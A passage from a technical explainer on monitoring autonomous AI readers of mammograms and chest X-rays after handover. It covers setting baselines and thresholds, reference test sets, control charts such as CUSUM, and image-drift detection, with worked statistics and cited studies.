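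The headline gain is weak evidence on whether clearing exams is safe, because a cleared exam can't lead to a recall or a detection. Both increases must come from how the radiologists read the remaining 11,384 exams with AI support. Clearing missed 11 cancers that the standard readers found among the 19,917 cleared exams. That is 5.5 per 10,000 cleared exams, or 5.6% of the cancers the standard readers found. (The AI strategy missed 13 other cancers that the standard readers found, but a radiologist had looked at those exams.) According to ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), only one of the two standard readers had spotted the cancer in 91% of the misses, which suggests that they were hard to see. The company also states that Transpara is certified as a reading aid and not for autonomous use.

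Eleven is probably too low because AITIC could not measure interval cancers, which the human readers missed as well. In Larsen and colleagues' Norwegian data, with the same version of Transpara and the same cut-off, the cleared exams held about two interval cancers for every cancer found at screening. If the ratio were the same in Córdoba, the cleared exams there would hold about 32 cancers. Radiologists would have missed most of these anyway, so they are a weak argument for keeping the readers. Interval cancers still matter for the baseline, because if a programme starts counting them only after handover, its misses will appear to triple.

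Nine of the 11 misses were in tomosynthesis exams, in which the machine takes X-rays from several angles and builds a layered picture of the breast. The AI cleared about 9,100 of these exams and 10,800 ordinary mammograms, so the miss rates were about 10 and 2 per 10,000 cleared exams, respectively. Chance would rarely produce a difference this large. Transpara may be worse at reading tomosynthesis, or the radiologists may be better at it and so catch more of the AI's misses. In either case, a programme that uses both kinds of exam needs a separate baseline for each.

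### How precise the baseline can be

Some parts of the baseline take weeks to measure and others take years. Suppose the invented programme from the first section runs its AI in shadow operation on 10,000 exams. The AI clears 6,000, and the radiologists find 4 cancers among them. The standard error of a share *p* measured on *n* exams is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.005,$$

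so the programme knows its normal-call rate to within about one percentage point. It knows the number of misses far less well. A count of 4 is compatible with a true average anywhere from 1 to 10. Even AITIC's 11 misses leave a range of roughly 3 to 10 per 10,000 cleared exams. Narrowing that to within 20% either way would take about 100 misses, and at AITIC's rate about 180,000 cleared exams.

Finding no misses can also mislead. If the true miss rate is *r*, the chance of seeing none in *n* cleared exams is about $e^{-nr}$, which falls to 5% when *nr* is 3. A hospital that finds no misses in 3,000 cleared exams can therefore rule out only rates above 3 in 3,000, or 10 per 10,000. With AITIC's AI, a sample of that size would probably have shown no misses about one time in five.

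Few hospitals will see enough disease to measure the AI's accuracy well on their own, so they will have to pool their results with others that use the same AI version and similar scanners. The normal-call rate and the spread of scores don't need pooling. A hospital should measure these separately for each machine, over more than a few weeks. Kelly and colleagues saw large swings from week to week in London and considered their eight weeks too short to judge stability.

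### Choosing the threshold and rehearsing

The hospital can now set its own threshold, using cancer cases from past exams and current images from shadow operation. In Aberdeen, this would have meant setting a separate threshold for each version of the scanner software.

A second study by Plesner's team, published in 2024, shows the effect of this choice. According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), the study included 1,961 patients from four Danish hospitals, of whom 1,231 had a finding worth reporting. At the strictest setting, with a sensitivity of 99.9%, the AI cleared 24.5% of the other 730 X-rays. At 98%, it cleared 52.7%. The looser setting therefore clears about 385 healthy people instead of 179, but misses about 25 abnormal X-rays instead of 1.

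That may be an acceptable trade, since at these settings the AI had fewer critical misses than the radiology reports. But when the researchers loosened the threshold until the AI missed as many X-rays as the reports did, its mistakes were on average more serious. Plesner concluded that an AI reporting alone has to be more sensitive than a radiologist to maintain the standard of care.

The miss rate also depends on how "normal" is defined. The 2023 study required an X-ray with no abnormal findings, while the 2024 study also accepted minor findings from a predefined list. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* notes that the profession has no agreed definition, and that a normal X-ray in a young, healthy patient may look different from one in an older patient with chronic lung disease. If a hospital changes its definition after handover, its miss rate will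 change even if the AI's performance hasn't drifted.

Kelly and colleagues had no diagnoses yet for the London trial, so they adjusted the AI's threshold by recall rate. They wanted that rate to be at most two percentage points above the first reader's, and predicted arbitrations to stay below 2.5 times the human-only level. These limits are sensible for an AI that acts as a second reader, but an AI that clears exams alone could meet both and still miss too many cancers. Its threshold therefore also needs to be set using past cases with known diagnoses.

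Supervised reporting, in which the AI drafts the normal reports and a radiologist signs them, mostly tests the surrounding system. At the time of the London trial, the British screening software could not write AI results back automatically, and eight of the nine services that Kelly and colleagues interviewed still relied on paper. Google's AI also could not process mammograms with implants, missing views or extra views, so somebody had to send those to a human reader. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* (2025) describes similar problems in Moscow, where early tests found faults in how the AI labelled and displayed its results. The Moscow team had run five rounds of calibration tests by January 2023, when the city's health insurance began paying for AI readings.

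British hospitals have to stop at this stage for now, because the rules on medical radiation require a human to sign each report.

### The reference test set

Once radiologists stop reading the cleared exams, a hospital needs a way to check the AI without new labels. One way is to keep a reference test set, a fixed collection of exams with known answers, and rerun the AI on it whenever something changes.

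Britain already has a baseline for human readers in PERFORMS, a quality scheme in which the screening programme's readers judge the same difficult mammograms each year. According to *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, each set has 60 cases from British screening centres, with many more cancers than normal screening. Experienced radiologists chose the cases and marked each tumour using the pathology report of the biopsy. In 2023 an expert checked the marks for all 328 malignant lesions against the biopsy locations.

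*Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography* (Taib, James, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) used ten of these sets, 600 cases in all, to compare two successive versions of the AI system Lunit Insight MMG with more than 1,200 human readers. The AUC was 0.93 for the old version and 0.94 for the new one, a difference that chance could explain. Specificity was 87.4% for the old version and 88.2% for the new one, against a human average of 79.0%. The new version's sensitivity was 88.7%, against 83.2% for the readers.

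The comparison between versions is more trustworthy than the comparison with people. Readers who know that a test is full of cancers may call back more women than they would at work, which would lower their measured specificity. The proportion of cancers in the test doesn't change how the software scores each exam. Because both versions judged the same cases, a hospital can also list which cancers the update newly detects or misses, as Larsen and colleagues did in Norway, instead of relying on the average.

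The vendor should never receive the images or the answers. If it trains the next version on them, that version will do well on the test set whether or not it is better with new patients. Kelly and colleagues similarly replaced every woman whose images had already been used to train or test Google's AI. The images and answers are easier to keep from the vendor if the software runs on the hospital's own computers, as Oxipit says ChestLink does. Google's AI ran in the cloud, so each test would send the images outside the hospital, which would need a contract that forbids the vendor to keep them.

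The hospital should run the test set before every new version of the AI goes live, including changes that a regulator has approved in advance, and after every scanner upgrade. An upgrade can't alter images the scanner took years ago, so rerunning them shows whether the AI itself has changed. If Aberdeen had owned a test set of images from scanner software version 1.7, Mia would have given them the same scores after the upgrade to 1.8, while its callbacks on live exams tripled. The staff would have learned that Mia had not changed and that they should look at the images or the patients. The test would not have shown them that Mia was now unreliable on the new images.

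A fixed set also can't measure how the AI performs on new kinds of patients. If it contains no women under 50, it can't show how well the AI reads their exams when the programme starts inviting them. It also can't be used to estimate the miss rate among cleared exams, because disease is far more common in the set than in routine practice.

*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, suggests re-evaluating some kinds of AI on updated local exams at least once a year, and warns hospitals not to assume that a vendor's improvements will carry over to their own patients. With only yearly checks, an AI that reports alone could keep making errors for up to a year before the hospital finds them. After a scanner change, it is safer to return that machine to shadow operation until the hospital has measured its normal-call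 rate and set a threshold, and to keep the old test set for checking the AI itself.

### What to record at handover

Since October 2024, British providers have had to keep an inventory of software that helps to interpret X-rays and similar images. As the draft guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists (RCR) lists them, the entries are the company, the brand, the current version, and the years in which the hospital first installed the software and installed that version. That is a start, but it won't help anyone recognise drift. On the day radiologists stop reading the cleared exams, the hospital should also have on file:

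- The model and software version of every scanner, with image-processing settings and the date of the last change.
- The threshold for each scanner, who chose it, and which exams they used.
- The normal-call rate and the full spread of scores for each scanner, site and age group, week by week, so that later staff know how much ordinary weeks differ.
- The number of misses found among cleared exams and the number of cleared exams checked, with the range that chance allows. Later random audits will need the same denominator.
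- The written definition of "normal" and of a miss, the source of the labels, and how long the hospital followed patients.
- The recall rate, cancer detection rate and interval cancer rate from the years before the AI.
- The AI's score for every exam in the reference test set, and a copy of the exams that it missed in shadow operation.
- The kinds of exam that the AI must not report, and who reads them.
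- The person responsible for monitoring, whom RCR's *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* advises departments to designate and have report regularly to the clinical director.

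## Tracking normal-call rates and score distributions

After handover, the AI still scores every exam, including those no radiologist reads. A hospital should first monitor how many exams the AI clears each week, because counting them takes almost no effort and needs no labels. It should count separately for each scanner, scanner software version, site and patient group, because a fault in any one of them may not show up in a pooled figure.

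In *Model Drift Analysis in Real-World Use*, published on the website of the vendor DeepHealth, Onieva, Louis and colleagues (2022) followed a mammography AI through 303,222 American exams over one year. The share of exams that it flagged differed by less than 1.5 percentage points between any two months, and they concluded that there was no significant drift. But this share was pooled across 66 clinical settings. If the flag rate at one average-sized setting had doubled from, say, 13% to 26%, the pooled rate would have risen by only 0.2 percentage points.

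### A chart with fixed limits

The simplest control chart plots the weekly normal-call rate against limits it would rarely cross by chance alone. For example, a programme that screens 1,000 women a week might have a baseline rate of 87.0%, the share of Aberdeen mammograms that Mia would have cleared after recalibration.

1. Take the baseline rate from shadow operation, here 87.0%.
2. Calculate the standard error for the week's number of exams. For 1,000 exams it is $\sqrt{0.87 \times 0.13 / 1000}$, or 1.06 percentage points.
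3. Draw limits three standard errors above and below the baseline, here at 83.8% and 90.2%.
4. Plot each week's rate, and investigate any week outside the limits.

If the AI's flag rate doubled from 13% to 26%, a smaller jump than the one in Aberdeen, the normal-call rate would fall to 74%. That is about 12 standard errors below the baseline, and the chart would show the drop in the first week.

The limits widen as the number of exams falls. For a scanner with 250 exams a week, the standard error is 2.1 points and the limits are 80.6% and 93.4%. Weekly rates also tend to vary more than the formula predicts, because patients don't arrive at random. If the baseline weeks spread more widely than the formula allows, the hospital should set the limits from the measured spread.

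A fixed-limit chart is slow to reveal small changes because it uses only one week's data at a time. According to the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, such a chart gives a false alarm about once in 370 points and takes 44 points on average to detect a shift of one standard error, which is about ten months on a weekly chart.

### Adding up small deviations

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart catches small shifts sooner by carrying each week's deviation forward to the next. The hospital first converts the week's rate into a distance from the baseline, measured in standard errors, and calls it *z*. It then updates two running sums, one for rises and one for falls:

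$$S^{+}_t = \max(0,\; S^{+}_{t-1} + z_t - k), \qquad S^{-}_t = \max(0,\; S^{-}_{t-1} - z_t - k).$$

The allowance *k* stops ordinary variation from building up. Hospitals usually set it to half the shift they want to catch quickly, so *k* = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard error. The chart gives an alarm when either sum passes a limit *h*, usually 4 or 5.

In this invented example, a scanner upgrade before week 4 lowers the AI's scores slightly. The baseline is 87.0%, *k* is 0.5 and *h* is 5.

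| Week | Normal-call rate | *z* | Sum for rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.5% | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 87.6% | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 86.8% | −0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 88.9% | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 88.1% | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 89.2% | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| 7 | 88.3% | 1.2 | 4.1 |
| 8 | 89.0% | 1.9 | 5.5 |

In week 5, for example, the sum is 1.3 + 1.0 − 0.5 = 1.8. It passes 5 in week 8, although no single week comes near the fixed limit of 90.2%.

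With these settings, the textbook chapter gives an average delay of 10 points in detecting a shift of one standard error, against 44 for the fixed-limit chart. False alarms are also rarer, at one in 465 points. For a shift of three standard errors, the fixed-limit chart is slightly faster (2.0 points against 2.6), so the chapter notes that people often run both. It also describes a head start for use after a repair. Restarting both sums at half of *h* instead of zero cuts the delay for a one-standard-error shift from 10.4 points to 6.4. That would suit the weeks after a hospital resets a threshold, when the new setting may still be wrong.

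Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis*, tested CUSUM on the normal-call rate of a mammography AI, using exams from the American EMBED collection. When the rate shifted abruptly by 1.5 standard deviations, CUSUM detected the change after an average of 5 days, with about 293 days between false alarms. At 40 exams a day, the team expects almost no false alarms in 60 days.

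The change has to be large to be detected in five days. With 40 exams a day and Aberdeen's rate of 87%, one standard deviation of the daily rate is 5.3 percentage points, so the rate would have to move by about 8 points, or 1.5 standard deviations.

The choice of *k* and *h* makes a large difference, as an earlier experiment from the same FDA-led group shows. In *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models*, Prathapan, Samala and colleagues ran an AI on 100 cancer-free mammography exams a day. After 60 days they applied a noise-removing filter to the images, and the AI's specificity rose from 83.7% to 87.6%.

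| *k* | *h* | Average delay | Time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.1 days | 285 days |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4.1 days | 990 days |
| 1 | 4 | 7.1 days | 14,979 days |
| 1 | 5 | 8.9 days | none occurred |

The delays are probably too short. The daily specificity varied by 2.5 points, whereas 100 independent exams would give 3.7, perhaps because the team scored several images from each exam. A hospital that counts whole exams should expect to wait roughly twice as long. DIDSR, a division of the FDA, publishes a free program called *AIM-CU* that calculates *k*, *h* and the expected delay from the false-alarm rate the hospital can accept. According to its notes, the FDA has not evaluated the tools in DIDSR's catalogue for any specific use.

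### Why lost sensitivity barely moves the rate

These delays apply to a shift in the normal-call rate, and an AI can get much worse without causing one. Every cleared exam is either a missed cancer or a healthy exam that the AI correctly cleared, so

$$\text{normal-call rate} = p\,(1-Se) + (1-p)\,Sp,$$

where *p* is the prevalence (the share of exams with cancer), *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity. Take a prevalence of 0.7% and Mia's recalibrated figures from Aberdeen, a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 87.6%:

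$$0.007 \times 0.086 + 0.993 \times 0.876 = 87.05\%.$$

If sensitivity falls to 70%, the first term becomes 0.007 × 0.30 and the normal-call rate rises by 0.15 percentage points to 87.20%. The AI now misses 21 of the 70 cancers in every 10,000 exams instead of 6. The standard error for 10,000 exams is 0.34 points, more than twice the shift.

CUSUM doesn't solve this. At 1,000 exams a week, the shift is 0.14 standard errors. A standard approximation gives an average wait of about 280 weeks for an alarm, compared with about 465 weeks between false alarms if there were no shift. The programme would need about 113,000 exams a day for the shift to reach the 1.5 standard deviations in the 2026 study.

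By the same formula, a one-point change in specificity moves the normal-call rate by 0.993 points, about 140 times as much as a one-point change in sensitivity, which moves it by 0.007 points. The chart is therefore good for monitoring specificity but very poor for monitoring sensitivity when disease is rare.

Tracking the normal-call rate detects lost sensitivity better when disease is common. In the Danish hospitals where 72% of chest X-rays were abnormal, the AI classified 8.5% of exams as normal. If its sensitivity had fallen from 99.1% to 90%, that rate would have risen to 15%, an increase of about seven standard errors for a sample of 1,000 exams. Before handover, a hospital can run the same calculation with its own prevalence to find out how large a drop in sensitivity its chart could detect.

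*Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* applied a CUSUM chart to sensitivity in 200 simulated batches of 1,000 and reported that it quickly detected permanent drops. But that chart needs the labels that a programme loses when radiologists stop reading cleared exams.

### A rise in normal calls needs an alarm too

A rise in the normal-call rate can mean that scores have dropped on every exam, including those with cancer, even though the rise looks like better efficiency.

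In the filter experiment, for example, the filter raised specificity, which by itself is an improvement, and the chart gave an alarm because the normal-call rate had changed. All the exams were free of cancer, so the experiment couldn't show whether the filter had also pushed cancers below the threshold. A hospital that saw the same rise on its chart in live use couldn't tell either.

Using one threshold for every make of machine in the St. Gallen data, Blum and colleagues found a normal-call rate of 76.5% and a sensitivity of 90.5% on Siemens machines, against 95.0% and 65.7% on Philips machines (counting cancers diagnosed within a year of the screen). A manager who saw the normal-call rate rise from 76.5% to 95.0% after a change of scanner might well take it for an improvement, though the AI could be missing more cancers.

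Radiologists will complain about a fall in the normal-call rate anyway, so the hospital can make the chart more sensitive to rises. CUSUM keeps a separate sum for each direction, so each can have its own limit. Lowering *h* from 5 to 4 for rises alone would shorten the average delay in detecting a one-standard-error rise from about 10 weeks to about 8. False alarms for rises would increase from about one every 940 weeks to one every 340, which is still only one every six or seven years per chart.

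### Patients, seasons and changes that cancel

The normal-call rate can also change when the AI has not. Suppose a Danish-style hospital, where the AI clears 8.5% of chest X-rays, starts taking patients from primary care clinics, where only 20% of X-rays are abnormal. The same AI would clear 22.6% of the clinics' exams, so the hospital's overall rate would rise to 13.2% once those exams made up a third of the total. A fall in sensitivity from 99.1% to 92.6% would produce the same rise. Separate charts for hospital and clinic patients would distinguish the two causes, because the new referrals would leave both charts flat.

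Seasonal effects are harder to separate, since winter infections affect every clinic at once. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, distinguish predictable variation, which a hospital has to accept, from unexpected changes in the system, which it should investigate. For seasonal data, they suggest modelling the value expected at that time of year and charting the difference between the observed and expected values. The hospital needs at least a full year of baseline data. It also shouldn't keep refitting the model to recent months, or the expected values will follow a slow drift and the differences will stay near zero.

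Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, used past chest X-rays from two NHS trusts and two commercial AI products. For each exam, they used the patient's age and sex to estimate the probability *q* that the AI would report a given finding, such as a mass in the middle of the chest. To detect over-reporting, their chart tested whether the odds of a report had doubled. The chart's running sum rises by ln(2/(1 + *q*)) when the AI reports the finding and falls by ln(1 + *q*) when it doesn't.

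For a patient with an expected probability of 13%, a report adds 0.57 and no report subtracts 0.12. For an older patient with an expected probability of 40%, a report adds only 0.36, so an influx of older patients doesn't set off the chart. A second chart tested for halved odds, the change that matters most in autonomous reading.

Across 898 X-rays from one trust, most findings were stable. Four charts gave a signal, two for over-finding and two for under-finding. The researchers set each chart to give a false alarm about 5% of the time and did not correct for running many charts, so some of the four signals may be due to chance. Twenty independent charts at that setting would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Age and sex also capture only part of the difference between patients. The team could not analyse the other trust's scores because the platform kept its raw data for only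 30 days and the researchers extracted them too late.

A hospital that splits its counts by scanner, version, site and age group will get more false alarms because it runs more charts. Twenty weekly CUSUM charts that each give a false alarm every 465 weeks will together give one about every 23 weeks. That is tolerable if somebody has time to check each alarm. If nobody does, the hospital can raise *h*.

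Two changes can also cancel each other. If one scanner's rate rises from 87% to 92% while another's falls from 87% to 82%, and both do the same number of exams, the combined rate stays at 87%. Separate charts for each scanner reveal this, but they don't help when the changes affect the same exams. In the example with a prevalence of 0.7%, suppose that sensitivity falls to 70% and the share of women with cancer rises to 0.96%, perhaps because the programme has begun inviting women who had never been screened. The normal-call rate stays at 87.05%, but missed cancers rise from 6 to 29 per 10,000 exams.

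### Following the whole range of scores

The normal-call rate records only which side of the threshold each exam falls on. The scores hold more information, and the hospital already has them. One simple method is to divide the baseline scores into ten bands, each holding a tenth of the exams, and count the new exams that fall in each band every week. The hospital can chart each band with the same limits as the normal-call rate.

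In the Norwegian comparison of two Transpara versions, the update left the share of exams scoring 1 to 7 almost unchanged but cut the share scoring 1 from 12.2% to 9.0%, a drop of about three standard errors for 1,000 exams. A weekly count of exams scoring 1 would probably have revealed the version change within a week or two.

Scores also remain informative after a threshold is adjusted. In St. Gallen, separate thresholds for each make of machine brought the normal-call rates much closer together, at 87.1% for Siemens and 91.6% for Philips, but the AI still missed a larger share of the cancers on the Philips machines. The new thresholds did not change the scores. 53% of the Philips exams scored 3 or less, compared with at most about a quarter of the Siemens exams, so the scores would still have shown that the AI was handling the two makes very differently.

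Measures of the distance between two distributions, covered in the next section, can replace the ten separate counts. Both methods are limited when disease is rare. When 99.3% of exams come from healthy women, the distribution consists almost entirely of their scores, and 15 cancers that drop below the threshold in 10,000 exams won't visibly change it.

### The scores of confirmed cancers

To learn about sensitivity, a programme has to look at the cancers separately. When a radiologist calls back a woman whose exam the AI flagged and a biopsy confirms cancer, the programme can look up the AI's score for her exam. If those scores are falling towards the threshold, the AI is probably getting worse at detecting cancers, even if it still flags most of them.

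Because this chart leaves out the healthy exams, it can work with small numbers. Blum and colleagues found that screen-detected cancers had a median score of 75 on Siemens machines, with the middle half between 56 and 86. On Philips machines the median was 28, with the middle half between 16 and 45. If a hospital with the Siemens pattern changed to a machine with the Philips pattern, it would expect at least six of its next eight cancers to score below 56, compared with about two if nothing had changed. Without a change, six or more would score that low by chance in about one of every 240 sets of eight. At the Philips machines' rate of 33 cancers in two years, collecting eight would take about six months.

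That calculation includes every cancer that screening found, because radiologists had read all the mammograms. Under autonomous reading, only flagged cancers get a quick biopsy. With the single threshold of 23, the 12 Philips cancers that the AI missed would not have entered the chart. The median score of the other 21 would lie between 28 and 45, so the fall from 75 would still be obvious but would look smaller than it was. Collecting eight cancers would also take about nine months. A programme should therefore also track how many confirmed cancers score just above the threshold, since others like them have probably fallen just below it.

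Even that can fail. Suppose a fault drops a quarter of cancers from high scores to very low ones, for instance because the AI no longer recognises one type of tumour on a new machine's images. The AI clears those exams, but the cancers it still flags score as high as before, so their median doesn't move and no scores cluster near the threshold. The programme just finds fewer cancers. In the hypothetical programme from the first section, which finds 76 cancers per 10,000 women, a drop of a quarter is only about two standard errors.

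## Detecting drift from the images and from other algorithms

The charts in the previous section use only the AI's output. A hospital can also compare images from recent exams with those from the baseline period, or run other algorithms on the same exams and see where they disagree. Neither approach uses labels, so their value depends on how closely changes in the images or disagreements between algorithms track a loss of accuracy.

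### Comparing new exams with the baseline

The simplest comparison uses the image headers. Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, followed chest X-rays at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston through the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The share taken with the beam passing from front to back rose from under 20% to over 40% by mid-2020. The heart looks larger in these images than in the standard back-to-front view, and over the same period the AI's AUC for detecting an enlarged heart fell. A weekly count of the view positions in the headers would have pointed staff to a likely cause.

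Headers don't record every change, so detectors also compare the images themselves. Because an image has too many pixels to compare one by one, the detector runs each image through an encoder, a neural network that condenses it into a list of perhaps 500 numbers. Similar images get similar lists.

For *CheXstray* (2022), Soin, Merkow and colleagues trained their own encoder on X-rays from one Spanish hospital. Its successor, MMC+, which Merkow and colleagues tested in Boston, uses a large network already trained on many kinds of medical images. They switched because a hospital that retrains its encoder can no longer compare new exams with its old baseline.

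A two-sample test then estimates how often two sets of exams would differ this much by chance. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, did it this way:

1. Take 200 baseline exams and 200 new ones, and encode them all.
2. Measure the distance between the two sets. The team approximated the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which transforms the encoded numbers, averages them within each set and compares the averages. The transformation makes the averages sensitive to the spread and shape of the data as well as its centre.
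3. Mix the 400 exams, split them at random into two groups of 200 and measure the distance again. Repeat this 999 times.
4. Count the random splits, *b*, with a distance at least as large as the real one. The p-value is (1 + *b*)/1000, and a value below 0.05 gives an alarm.

A second kind of test trains a classifier to tell old exams from new ones. If the classifier does better than guessing on exams it hasn't seen, the two sets differ. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) compared this method with two others on 130,486 photographs of the retina. With 500 images for training and 500 for testing, the classifier detected every simulated shift towards lower-quality images or towards patients with other eye conditions. Only the classifier detected a shift in the patients' sex, and even with 30,000 training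 images it did so only 79% of the time.

The difficulty of detecting a shift is a poor guide to its importance. In the same data, an AI's sensitivity for diabetic eye disease was 66% for both men and women, so a change in the ratio of men to women would hardly have mattered. Sensitivity ranged from 50% to 79% across ethnic groups, although the lowest figure comes from only 261 test images.

These tests also need many exams. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group. They gradually added extra men to the new set until they made up half of it. With 500 images in each set, the test never detected the change. With 4,000, it detected the change once the extra men made up 40% of the new set. A large hospital may take 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small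 one needs months. The test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it only detected an increase in those over 65 once it reached 30%.

With very large samples, even trivial differences become statistically significant. Merkow and colleagues found that p-values on their Boston data repeatedly crossed the alarm threshold when nothing substantial had changed.

### Measuring the size of a change

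A distance measure avoids this problem by showing how large the change is. One common choice is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of shares. If *p* is the share of baseline exams in each category, *q* the share of new exams and *m* the average of the two, then

$$\text{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}.$$

It is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two sets have no category in common. Suppose the share of front-to-back X-rays rises from 20% to 40%, roughly as in Boston. The average shares are 30% and 70%, so

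$$\text{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.2\log_2\tfrac{0.2}{0.3} + 0.8\log_2\tfrac{0.8}{0.7}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.4\log_2\tfrac{0.4}{0.3} + 0.6\log_2\tfrac{0.6}{0.7}\right) \approx 0.035.$$

For 1,000 new exams with an unchanged mix, chance alone would give about 0.0002, so this is a very large change. The older Kullback–Leibler divergence compares *q* directly with *p* instead of with their average, so it becomes infinite when a category is new, such as a scanner model the hospital didn't own before. The Jensen–Shannon divergence still gives a usable number in that case.

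The same measure works on the AI's outputs, but like the control chart, it performs poorly when disease is rare. In the earlier example, where sensitivity falls from 91.4% to 70%, the divergence between the old and new normal-call rates is about 0.000004, which is smaller than the roughly 0.00002 that chance alone produces in a sample of 10,000 exams.

### Combining the signals

A hospital that tracks dozens of header fields and hundreds of encoded numbers needs a way to summarise them. CheXstray compares each one with its baseline, scales the difference by that signal's normal variation and adds up the results, giving more weight to the signals that had followed the AI's accuracy most closely in earlier data.

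Soin and colleagues tested it on a year of Spanish X-rays by adding images that the AI had not trained on. Mixing in side views lowered the AUC from above 0.9 to about 0.85 and the combined score to about −4. With side views alone, the AUC was about 0.75 and the combined score about −8. This is encouraging, but a header check would also have caught the side views. When the team removed the header data and added three children's X-rays for every adult one, the combined score fell much further than the AUC.

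The Boston study tested MMC+ on a real change, using all 90,581 chest X-ray exams that the hospital took from July 2019 to June 2021. Each day, MMC+ compared the headers, encoded images and AI scores from the last 30 days with those from October to December 2019. It produced a number that rises with drift, and the team set the alarm threshold at 10 in advance. The number began to climb in mid-March 2020 and crossed the threshold about four weeks after Massachusetts declared a state of emergency on 10 March. The alarm lagged partly because the 30-day window still contained older exams. There were no false alarms before the emergency.

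The number then stayed high until the data ended. When Merkow and colleagues replaced the baseline with exams from the last three months of 2020, it returned to its normal range, but the AI's AUC for an enlarged heart was still low in those months. A new baseline stops the alarm even if nobody has repaired the AI, so a hospital needs to measure the AI's accuracy before adopting one.

### Telling one kind of drift from another

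An alarm is more useful if the hospital knows what changed. If disease has become more common, adjusting the AI's output may be enough, but the same adjustment can make performance worse if the cause is a new scanner. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, MICCAI 2025) presents a method for telling these two causes apart.

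Their program runs one test on the AI's scores and another on the encoded images. If the two together show a shift, the program estimates the current disease prevalence from the scores and resamples the labeled baseline exams to match it. It then repeats the image test. If the difference disappears, only prevalence has changed. If it remains, the images themselves have changed, and repeating the score test shows whether prevalence has changed too.

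With 500 new images, the method correctly identified 91% of changes in prevalence, 87% of changes in the images and 75% of cases with both. The team tested it on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina. The encoder that worked best for detecting image changes had learned from everyday photographs and not from medical images, which makes the method cheap to adopt. (Ben Glocker, one of the researchers, works part-time for the mammography AI vendor DeepHealth.)

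The method can't distinguish a new scanner from a new group of patients, because both change the images. The team suggests adding header data to separate the two. It tested the prevalence estimates on large changes, such as pneumonia rising from 4% to 20% of X-rays, and for mammograms it used breast density instead of cancer. A rise in cancers from 80 to 120 per 10,000 women would be much harder to detect. The estimates also depend on the AI scoring diseased exams as it always has. If the AI starts giving some cancers low scores, the loss of sensitivity could appear as a drop in prevalence.

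### Does image drift mean lost accuracy?

Images can change a lot without the AI becoming less accurate. Kore and colleagues found that their AI's AUC, averaged over 14 findings, stayed fairly stable through the first wave of COVID-19, although the two-sample test detected the wave after a delay. But an average can hide a rise in AUC for one finding and a fall for another. Merkow and colleagues calculated how often each finding's AUC stayed within three standard deviations of its baseline average.

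| Finding | AUC in its usual range when MMC+ gave no alarm | AUC in its usual range during an alarm | What happened to the AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 71% of windows | 5% | Fell and stayed low |
| Lung opacity (a hazy or white area) | 83% | 10% | Rose |
| Fluid in the lungs | 85% | 81% | Moved both ways |
| Collapsed lung | 100% | 100% | Varied widely from the start |

The alarm marked a period when the AI's accuracy had become unpredictable, but it didn't show whether accuracy had improved or worsened. Because the alarm never stopped, the comparison is mostly between the months before and after one epidemic began. Even in windows without an alarm, the AUC for an enlarged heart was above or below its usual range 29% of the time.

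*Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) gives a clearer case. It tested an AI that labels small patches of microscope tissue images as tumour or normal. The baseline was 33,560 patches from three hospitals that used the same scanner, and the test added two hospitals with other scanners. At both added hospitals, the MMD was about 25 times the normal variation between baseline batches, but the AUC fell by about 0.25 at one and rose slightly at the other. By another distance measure, the hospital where the AUC rose had drifted twice as far as the one where it fell.

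Badea and colleagues tested the relationship more directly, using two public chest X-ray AIs. They took the list of numbers that each AI computes internally for an image and altered it in ways that the AI's final layer ignores, so the AI's scores did not change. The image test still gave an alarm all six times. They also altered the X-rays in 30 ways, such as adding blur or noise. The image test gave an alarm for 97% of these changes, and the same test on the AI's scores gave one for 52%.

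Accuracy can also fall while the images look the same. In an experiment with two other AIs, the team altered the AIs' internal numbers so that all the scores moved by a fixed amount. The four larger shifts made the predicted probabilities less accurate. The score test detected all four, but the image test detected none. The image test had detected most such shifts on the first two AIs, so its ability to detect them depends on the AI. The shifts left the AUC unchanged because every image's score moved by the same amount. With a fixed threshold, though, a downward shift would still make the AI miss more disease.

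These experiments were done inside the network, not on patients, and the first two AIs had AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the team's own minimum. Still, the experiments show that the presence or absence of an alarm isn't enough to tell whether the AI has become worse.

### Estimating accuracy from the AI's own scores

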